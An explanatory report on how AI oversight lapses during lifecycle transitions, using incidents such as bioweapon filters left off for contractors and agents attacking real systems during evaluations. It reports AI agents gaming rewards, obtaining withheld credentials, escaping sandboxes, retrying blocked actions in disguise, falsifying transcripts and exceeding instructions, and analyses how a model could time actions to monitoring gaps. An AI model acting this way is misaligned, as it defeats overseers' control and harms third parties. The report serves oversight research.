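# Oversight gaps during lifecycle transitions of AI systems

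## Transitions, coverage and the ways oversight lapses

Companies test and monitor an AI system in a particular state, meaning one version running on certain machines and open to certain people. That state changes when staff start to use a model that was still in training last week, when a release opens it to customers, when an engineer swaps a component or moves the system to another data centre, and when the company retires it. The company has to extend its tests and monitoring to each new state, and sometimes it fails to. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic began to release models behind filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on the models' conversations with contractors until April 2026.

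A *transition* is a change in an AI system's version, configuration, location or permitted use. It begins when the system leaves its old state and ends when the new state has been fully checked. An engineer may make the change in a second, but the transition stays open until someone confirms that the safeguards work in the new state. In the contractors' case, it stayed open for eleven months.

Training produces *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A *checkpoint*, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved during training. The *serving stack* sits between the weights and the user. It consists of the code that runs on the hardware, the numerical precision of the calculations, the routing that picks a model for each request, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the classifiers and the tools. A *monitor* is a person or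 program that reviews a system's actions as they happen or afterwards. A *blocking classifier* is a program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and stops prohibited ones. The contractors' conversations lacked this kind of filter.

*Coverage* is the share of a system's actions that reach a working monitor. It can vary widely between kinds of traffic within one company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives sampling rates for internal use. One monitoring program read both the model's output and the text before it. This program sampled 25% of the exchanges that contained actions in the most common agent software, which lets a model carry out a long series of actions by itself. It sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had separate monitors, and most evaluations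 fell outside the main monitoring system.

Coverage of early actions can exceed the sampling rate because each exchange includes the transcript so far, giving the program several chances to sample the same action. If an action appears in ten exchanges and the program samples each independently at 25%, the probability of sampling the action at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the probability is about 2%.

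### From training to retirement

Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic has published a good deal about the early stages of its lifecycle. The later stages described below are ones that any deployed model can go through.

1. **Training to first internal use.** The developer picks a checkpoint and lets its own staff work with it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it widened internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use, as IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes.
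2. **Testing and human-feedback work.** Evaluators and contractors get access, often with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the reason: safeguards get in the way of measuring what a model can do.
3. **Evaluated checkpoint to served model.** The company settles on a final checkpoint, builds the serving stack around it and opens it to outsiders. For Mythos Preview these were a small set of customers.
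4. **Changes to a system in use.** The developer trains the model further or edits its prompt, classifiers or tools.
5. **Moves between hardware, hosts and clouds.** The same model starts to run on other chips or on another company's servers.
6. **Maintenance or failure of the monitors.** During Mythos Preview's internal use, Anthropic replaced one monitor with a version that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. A swap like that changes the oversight of a model even if the model itself stays the same.
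7. **Rollback and restart.** The operator returns to an earlier version or saved state. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, because the model had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an older checkpoint.
8. **Retirement.** The company withdraws the model, and then has to find every copy, account and access key that still works.

AI systems sometimes return to an earlier stage of their lifecycle, and transitions can overlap. Mythos Preview was rolled back during training, before any customer had it, and a widely used model may be changed and moved in the same week that its monitors undergo maintenance.

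Each transition also has its own steps. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots and other embodied agents as its case study, gives a new version of a component eight possible states. A *registered* version is in the registry but cannot yet run in the live system. It becomes *validated* after compatibility checks on paper, *sandboxed* after trials in isolation, and *shadowed* after running beside the live system on real inputs without controlling anything. It can become *active* only after these steps. The other states are *demoted*, *rejected* and *rolled back*. An operator who follows such a scheme can always tell how much checking a new version has had. However, the scheme has no state for retirement, and its states describe the component but not the monitor that watches it, which may also be changing.

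### Four ways oversight lapses

The AI system in use may no longer be the one that was tested, just as a wiring certificate becomes partly out of date when the homeowner replaces the fuse box. Reviews before internal use run this risk because they have to happen early. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic's evidence for these reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, but concedes that any obvious fix would be expensive.

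Oversight can also lapse because someone turns a monitor off and forgets to turn it back on, or because no one adds monitoring to a new part of a system. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, describes a case of the second kind. An employee whose AI use fell outside automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and staff learned of them when one deleted a large number of jobs.

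Records and settings can disappear as well. A phone restored from last month's backup no longer blocks the numbers its owner blocked last week. A shop that replaces its camera recorder and throws the old one away cannot give the police Tuesday's footage. After the job deletion, Anthropic believed that the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but it had no monitoring record to confirm this. The contractors' case had the same problem on a larger scale, because the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so there was nothing to send to a reviewer. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists missing logs first among the reasons users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output.

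The fourth lapse is organisational, and occurs when nobody is responsible for oversight during a transition, as when each team assumes that another is handling it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real computer systems during tests, because a third-party test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. The company had spent the spring tightening containment and monitoring, but wrote afterwards that this work had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

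A common remedy is to name owners. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls for an accountable person or team for every model, rule and policy, and for a record of what is running, when it changed and who approved it. That would help but may not be enough, because a register of assets omits handovers unless somebody adds them. In the July case, the model and the test environment presumably each had an owner, but nobody owned the handover between them.

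### Three layers at which a deployed system can change

Most of the parts of an AI system that an update can change are not its weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers.

| Layer | What can change |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training, distillation (training one model on another's output) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) |
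| System | System prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, access to tools, routing, the computing budget for an answer, the tokenizer that cuts text into units |
| Surface | Differences between the chatbot and the programming interface (API), or a swap of one model for another in the middle of a session |

Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many changes happen at the system layer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Someone who checked only the weights could not tell which of the two was running.

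A change at any layer can be a *silent update*, which Abraham and Bucknall's strict definition, used for scoring, describes as a change to behaviour or system that no disclosure ties to a named version and an effective date. A name such as "GPT-5" is too loose for this purpose because it denotes a product line, whereas a snapshot identifier denotes one fixed artifact. A *chain of custody* is a checkable link from the model evaluators tested to the model now serving users. None of the nine API providers in their audit offered outsiders a complete one.

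The taxonomy covers what outsiders could in principle observe, so it omits some things that matter for oversight, such as after-the-fact monitors and the low-level code that runs on the chips. Ferrario and Hatherley take a broader view and count changes to oversight workflows among the updates that can alter how people ought to read a system's output. They also separate change over time from difference between sites, since two copies of what looks like one system can diverge because their data or update schedules differ. A full description of a transition therefore has to specify which layer changed and in which copies.

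### Counting the actions nobody sees

The amount of activity that escapes monitoring depends on how busy the system is, how long each state lasts and how good the coverage is in that state. For a series of intervals *i*, the number of unobserved actions is

$$U = \sum_i a_i \, h_i \, (1 - c_i)$$

where $a_i$ is actions per hour, $h_i$ is the length of the interval in hours and $c_i$ is coverage, from 0 to 1.

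In a hypothetical month, a system performs 1,000 actions an hour. For 700 hours it runs normally with 99% coverage, which leaves 1,000 × 700 × 0.01 = 7,000 actions unseen. For another 10 hours engineers are moving it to new machines and coverage drops to 20%, which leaves 1,000 × 10 × 0.80 = 8,000 unseen. The move takes up 1.4% of the time but accounts for 53% of the unseen actions. Average coverage over the month is still 97.9%, which probably wouldn't concern anyone who looked only at the average.

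Raising normal coverage from 99% to 99.9% would cut the month's total from 15,000 to 8,700. Holding coverage at 90% during the move instead would cut it to 8,000 and require extra attention for only ten hours.

This result depends heavily on the 99% figure for normal coverage. If normal coverage were 25%, ordinary operation would leave 525,000 actions unseen, and the 8,000 from the move would add little to the total. Anthropic describes some internal traffic that is sampled at far lower rates. For such traffic, the number of unseen actions gives no reason to single out transitions, so the case for doing so has to rest on factors the formula leaves out.

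One of these is what happens after a monitor flags something. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted many cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the pipeline did not alert the researchers to either, probably because a later filter focused on other kinds of risk. Neither incident would increase *U*.

The formula also leaves out severity. It gives a deletion command the same weight as opening a file, and severe actions may be more common during a transition, when agents and engineers are likely to be moving data and changing permissions. Actions also differ in whether they can be reversed. Someone can rerun a deleted job, but nobody can recall model weights that have reached an outsider. Anthropic says its after-the-fact monitoring defends against "the threats that we can recover from". Threats that can't be recovered from require a safeguard that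 blocks the action before it happens, so a ten-hour lapse in blocking is worse than the same lapse in a monitor that can review the logs the next morning.

If harmful actions fall at random across the illustrative month, 2.1% of them go unseen, but the share rises to 80% if an agent can tell when the move is coming and delays its harmful actions until then. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its monitoring missed some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit this, partly because the model did not name the weaknesses when staff asked it to guess them. Anthropic therefore treated the missing coverage much like a fixed drop in the monitor's hit rate, which assumes that harmful actions fall at random. The guessing test supports that assumption only weakly, because a model planning to exploit the gaps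 would have reason not to name them.

thezvi argues that a developer need not leave any predictable gaps, and could give every output, however harmless it looks, some small random chance of review. Such a floor would barely change *U*. At 0.02%, the lowest rate in Anthropic's description, it would pick out about two of the 10,000 actions in the ten-hour move. What it would remove is the certainty of going unseen, and that helps only against a system that takes the risk of detection into account.

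## From training to first use inside the company

During training, a model's actions run in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep it away from the developer's own systems. First internal use takes the model out of that isolation. Staff connect it to their tools, give it credentials and assign it real work, and they tend to watch it less closely the better it performs. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that employees used Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent and occasionally gave it fairly sensitive access, although it had no permission to manage access controls. Even if the weights have not changed, first internal use is a transition in its own right because a mistake can now take down a job a colleague is running or leak a company document.

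Checks tied to public release come too late to cover a model's first use inside the company. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. If a company never releases a model, those checks may never happen. thezvi points to one such case in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an unnamed "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use.

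### The case for an earlier gate

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Testing before release suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but METR compares powerful AI models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security has to begin long before deployment. It wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It would also keep the tests before release, since they can prevent harm by outside users.

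A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them, even if no employee has used the model, so a gate at first internal use would not deal with all of these risks. METR accepts this and asks for better security before developers train more powerful models. The gate matters more for misuse by staff and unintended behaviour by the model, because both get much easier once the model has tools and access.

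Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also argued in April 2025 that release is too late for the first check. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Acharya and Delaney add that the most powerful systems are used internally for months before release. In that time they may be well ahead of anything the public can use, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI research, which makes them attractive to spies and thieves. They also worry that a model could run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers or corrupt the development of its successors. Checks at release would find such corruption only after the damage was done. Acharya and Delaney recommend that the US government evaluate internal systems and share intelligence to help companies defend them.

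The usual reply is that developers find problems through monitored internal use. Testers have to imagine situations in which a model might misbehave, whereas several hundred engineers working to real deadlines create them without trying. Anthropic relies on this argument, giving weight to data from early internal use because real work probably includes opportunities for the harmful actions it is worried about. thezvi, who disputes much else in the company's reasoning, agrees that such use is valuable if the company monitors it properly. But he doubts that Anthropic would notice everything it should, since it learned only through a retrospective review that its models had unintended internet access during evaluations.

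I.e. the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

A developer can hold a system briefly before internal use and also monitor it closely afterwards. Those who favor a hold and those who favor monitoring disagree about how long the hold should last and how much the developer should learn before it ends. Relying on monitoring works only for harm that the developer can undo.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

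Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives an unusually full account of such a gate. With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. Early snapshots could immediately be used in agentic coding tools, where a model can run commands with little human approval. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that, for 24 hours, Anthropic let only a small group test the first usable version and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent.

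Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a variant in which researchers suppressed the model's internal awareness that it was in a test
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities
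- measurements of how well it reasons without writing its reasoning down
- a replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding agents, with monitoring switched on
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse go/no-go check on the most acute risks but does not say which result would have counted as a no-go.

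The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with monitored use. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once it revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of following it. But the review also showed that the model had become harder to monitor. It was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and much better at reasoning without visible text. It also sometimes invented steps that it had not carried out or submitted proofs that it knew to be wrong. Anthropic judged that these habits were harder to spot than before but still detectable.

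### What the review missed

Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. One version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone was running. Several times the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases it broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

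Another incident occurred during a behavioural test of a version already in internal use. A simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

Anthropic believes that the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally. It had seen warning signs in training, where the model gamed its rewards, which led to Anthropic's February rollback, and got around network restrictions to reach the internet in about 0.01% of episodes. But the company could not tell how such behaviour would carry over to real work.

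Anthropic gives three reasons why the 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour. One is that the automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst actions are rare. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in a fraction $p$ of independent transcripts, testers need about $3/p$ transcripts. In internal use, Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 500,000. Testers would therefore need more than 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the first behaviour and more than 1.5 million for the second. The company's whole alignment assessment, of which the 24-hour review was a small part, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted transcripts.

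Testers are more likely to catch a model trying to get around restrictions if they concentrate on situations that provoke it. Mythos Preview did this most often when it lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked it. A test full of such obstacles should produce more failures per transcript than ordinary work does. Anthropic has since added targeted evaluations, but long sessions remain difficult to imitate.

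Another reason is that the hold, by restricting the model to a small group, limits the damage the model can do but also the variety of work the group can observe. The replay of real prompts was an attempt to get around this, but it probably helped less than it might seem, because people had written those prompts for older models. Anthropic attributes most of the new risk to Mythos Preview's greater capabilities and the new uses they made possible, and a week of old prompts would largely leave out those uses.

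Finally, the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. A longer hold would ease this pressure and give the team time to read more transcripts, but it would do little about the lack of variety. To address that, a company would have to widen access gradually, perhaps starting with staff whose agents have few permissions, and review the results before each expansion.

On tests that separate a model's inclinations from its abilities, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used also appeared safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if its failures do more harm and its users give it more freedom. A review before internal use therefore needs to consider both the model's behaviour and the access that staff are about to grant it.

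Anthropic said it would repeat the review before internal use for future models, rehearse it on an earlier snapshot and run more tests inside the agent software that its staff use. It is hard to tell from its later publications whether it has done so. Neither Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on such a review, though the company may have kept the step without describing it there.

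Both documents do report what monitoring found during internal use. In the September case, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started other agents with permission checks turned off. These actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. They resemble what Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview, so monitoring was still finding this kind of problem two model generations later.

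### How much internal use companies monitor

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. Its main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, the monitor normally receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the results. In one case, it caught an agent that had disguised suspicious content and split it into harmless-looking pieces. In response, OpenAI rewrote instructions that had encouraged the behaviour. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

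Anthropic has published no comparable single figure. In April 2026 it said its monitoring covered most internal use of agents. Besides the sampled monitor that reads prompts and outputs together, a second program read only the model's output and reasoning. In the most common agent software, it read all of this text for most internal users, rather than a sample. In August, after the incidents in its evaluations, Anthropic extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

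These statements do not show which company watches its models more closely, because OpenAI's percentage refers to coding traffic and Anthropic's descriptions refer to internal agents more generally. Coverage is uneven at both companies. A figure for staff use also leaves out other people with early access, such as the contractors whose conversations, The Next Web reported, ran without bioweapon filters.

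High coverage does not guarantee detection either. Suppose a monitor covers 99.9% of harmful actions and recognises 90% of those it covers. It would miss 0.1% of all harmful actions because of the gap in coverage and about 10% because it failed to recognise them. Closing the gap would hardly change the result, unless a model could identify the gap and direct its harmful actions there.

Anthropic's monitoring improved during Mythos Preview's internal use. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking it, and the company patched some of the weaknesses this exposed. The monitor used in the early weeks largely withstood five out of ten medium-effort human attack strategies. Its replacement, which reasons in writing, scored 7.5 out of ten. The company therefore relied on its weaker monitor when it knew least about the model. Testing the monitor against the new model, and fixing it if necessary,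 would be a sensible condition for ending the hold.

People also have to read what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, a second filtering stage discards about 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts and outputs, and researchers review roughly 50 cases a week. In a small test, staff planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them for review. The result is encouraging, but five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate.

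Both companies' coverage figures are for review after an agent has acted. OpenAI's monitor examines a session after it ends, and serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent can delete files in seconds. Stopping an action requires a sandbox or a blocking classifier. Anthropic uses one or the other for its most autonomous internal agents, but it had not tested either against the main dangers in its risk assessment. It thought that Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them.

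Blocking still has practical value. When Claude Code's automatic permission system stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra privileges, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the action and tried again. The system blocked the second attempt too. Later review can also improve blocking. Through monitoring, Anthropic found that the model very occasionally showed employees confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and it then added controls against this. The controls came after the first leaks because the company was relying on internal use to discover what needed blocking.

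### The dispute over Anthropic's risk discussion

METR's argument for earlier gates also applies to disclosure, because the public cannot judge the risk from a model it does not know exists. Anthropic had accepted a version of this duty in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.0, in force from February 2026, two events could oblige the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest risk report. For Mythos Preview, the latest report was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. The company published its discussion on 7 April, when it announced the model, and critics argued that both events had required it to publish sooner.

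The first event was public deployment of a significantly more capable model. Some outside partners had Mythos Preview weeks before 7 April. Critics said this early access already counted as public deployment, because Anthropic seemed to treat April's limited release as requiring a discussion, and they saw no principled difference between the first partners and the larger group that followed. Defenders answered that "public" most naturally means available to anyone, which Mythos Preview never was. On that reading, Anthropic may have published a discussion that this clause did not require.

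The second event was internal deployment of a model that posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic had 30 days to publish after determining that a model met this description. If it had determined this on the first day of internal use, the deadline would have been around 25 March, about two weeks before it published.

Anthropic's own assessment supports both sides. The company rated the risk of harmful autonomous action by Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Critics stress the increase, because the policy compares the new model with public ones. But a very low risk is arguably not a significant one, even if it has grown. The policy's wording does not settle whether there was a breach, and the case for one is weaker here than for the partners' early access.

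More seriously, the clause set no deadline for the determination itself. Even a company acting in good faith could use a model for months before deciding that it posed significant extra risk, and the 30 days would start only then. Anthropic did not understand the risk from the early versions of Mythos Preview when it deployed them, so an honest determination on 24 February might well have been wrong. A better rule would require a provisional determination as part of the go/no-go decision and a second one after the first few weeks of monitored use.

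## Testing and human-feedback work with safeguards reduced

While a company's staff get used to a new model, evaluators and contractors often have access to it too. Evaluators measure what the model can do. Contractors talk to it and rate its answers, which the company uses to train it further. Developers commonly and deliberately switch off some of the release safeguards for both groups.

A capability test should measure how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, which it cannot do while the safeguards are working. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Anthropic replayed three such exercises through the classifiers that protect its released models. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short units of text), while still processing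 the instructions, and they triggered on more than 40% of the model's turns in each exercise. Triggering once is enough to end a session, so these classifiers would stop a test before it measured anything.

Such a test could also mislead the developer, who uses the results to decide how strong the release safeguards must be. If filters keep interrupting the model, it may look less capable than it is, and the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

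Developers remove more safeguards for some tests than for others. In the exercises described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models lacked the classifiers and monitoring that guard against misuse but kept their safety training. For some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well.

Feedback work also requires raw output, because raters can't judge the model's answer if a filter has replaced it with a notice. Some contractors do red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful answers out of the model so that the company can correct them. These are good reasons to stop blocking for particular people on particular tasks, but not to stop recording what they ask. It is also hard to see why most raters would need an exemption from a bioweapon filter.

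### How an exemption spread to 50,000 people

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters came from a setting that the company meant only for internal use. The setting stopped the biological classifiers from blocking anything, and it was also active on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback. The Next Web, quoting Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. They generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026 while the classifiers weren't blocking anything.

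Whoever designed the flag could assume that its users were employees. Nobody seems to have revisited that assumption when the flag reached tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not vetted. Outside vendors had vetted them instead, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even someone seeking help with an already known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic now thinks such a person could probably have been hired by one of these vendors. The vast majority of contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models, which allowed far more misuse than rating a fixed set of answers would.

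The flag also turned off the classifiers' log, and an empty log looks the same whether a classifier has found nothing or is not running. Anthropic could investigate only because it had kept the raw transcripts. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the eleven months, and Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations touched on material that could be used for either harmless or harmful ends.

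The review is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about red-teamers. Their job includes asking for dangerous material, so a malicious red-teamer would be hard to tell from the rest. A random sample of 30 from 378 transcripts has only about an 8% chance of including any particular one. Staff also had no reason to open conversations that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi is less sure that short conversations are safe, because someone whose project lacks one piece of knowledge may need only one answer.

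In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 when the gap was nine months old, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" without considering the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now says the risk at the time was "low", and that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

That inference seems right, since if one gap survived a company-wide risk assessment, others could have too. thezvi concludes from this that if someone said they had got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a route where no classifier was running, rather than tricked one.

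Two other failures at Anthropic fit this pattern. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off the company that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. The other failure involved the unmonitored agents that deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster. According to thezvi, those agents skipped permission checks because of legacy instructions, presumably written for work in which skipping the checks did little harm.

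### The evaluation incidents of July 2026

While a contractor's conversation with a model can leak dangerous information, an agent in a cybersecurity test can act on other people's computers. With the classifiers off, evaluators depend on the test environment to contain the agent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed tests in which models had acted against real systems.

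OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that during an internal evaluation its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later described the models in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* as "operating under reduced safeguards".

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to exploit a specified software vulnerability. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they shared a software repository that did not keep its users apart. Roughly 1,200 of them began communicating through it, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks that the benchmark's developers had included by accident. METR concluded that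 the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark scored them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later, on 11 July. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, OpenAI teams had also seen misaligned agent activity in late May without raising an alarm. The missing safeguards therefore included a boundary between the agents and, just as important, a rule requiring someone to stop the test.

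Reviewing the records afterwards was a poor substitute, because the agents had tampered with some of them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its figures are approximate because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly the week from 7 to 13 July, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

The agents also got into systems beyond Hugging Face, including an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has since centralized incident response. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that the company also paused frontier models on its research clusters wherever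 they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and moved some to more secure environments. In late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic has since said that carefully checking every internet connection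 before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the fictional target's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the public registry removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

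Anthropic's first search was incomplete. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company could affirm that these were the only incidents. There was a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

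Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the set-up might be enough if a false prompt had simply misled the models, but if they also tend to explain away signs of danger, evaluators need safeguards that work whatever the model concludes about its surroundings.

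Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts more weight on the set-up. Irregular's staff had checked that the fictional company's name was free but overlooked the real domain, which several customers' models then targeted. Irregular sees nothing notable in any particular model's behaviour, since the site was easy to exploit and most frontier models could have done it. Because Irregular built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The two explanations are compatible, since a shared vendor's mistake can open the same gap at several developers at once and the resulting harm depends partly on the models.

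In AISI's test, by contrast, the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfigured network, and the model's cyber safeguards had also been removed on purpose. According to Anthropic, the institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In September, Anthropic was still planning its own alignment assessment of the transcripts.

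On 3 August, AISI also contacted OpenAI about a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI has promised to review how it handles outside evaluators' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions it expects them to have. Anthropic has added a simulated version of the AISI case, which also draws on Anthropic's own incidents, to its pre-release tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of this scenario, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

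### Safer tests and narrower exemptions

On 31 August Anthropic published practices it now asks every organisation to follow when testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a test should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, offline and under close human supervision.

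Verification would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, because each depended on a connection that nobody knew was open. It would have helped less at OpenAI, where the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and not at all at AISI, where the connection was intentional. Irregular adds that evaluators should recheck a test's contents as well as its network, because someone may register a fictional company's name as a real domain between runs.

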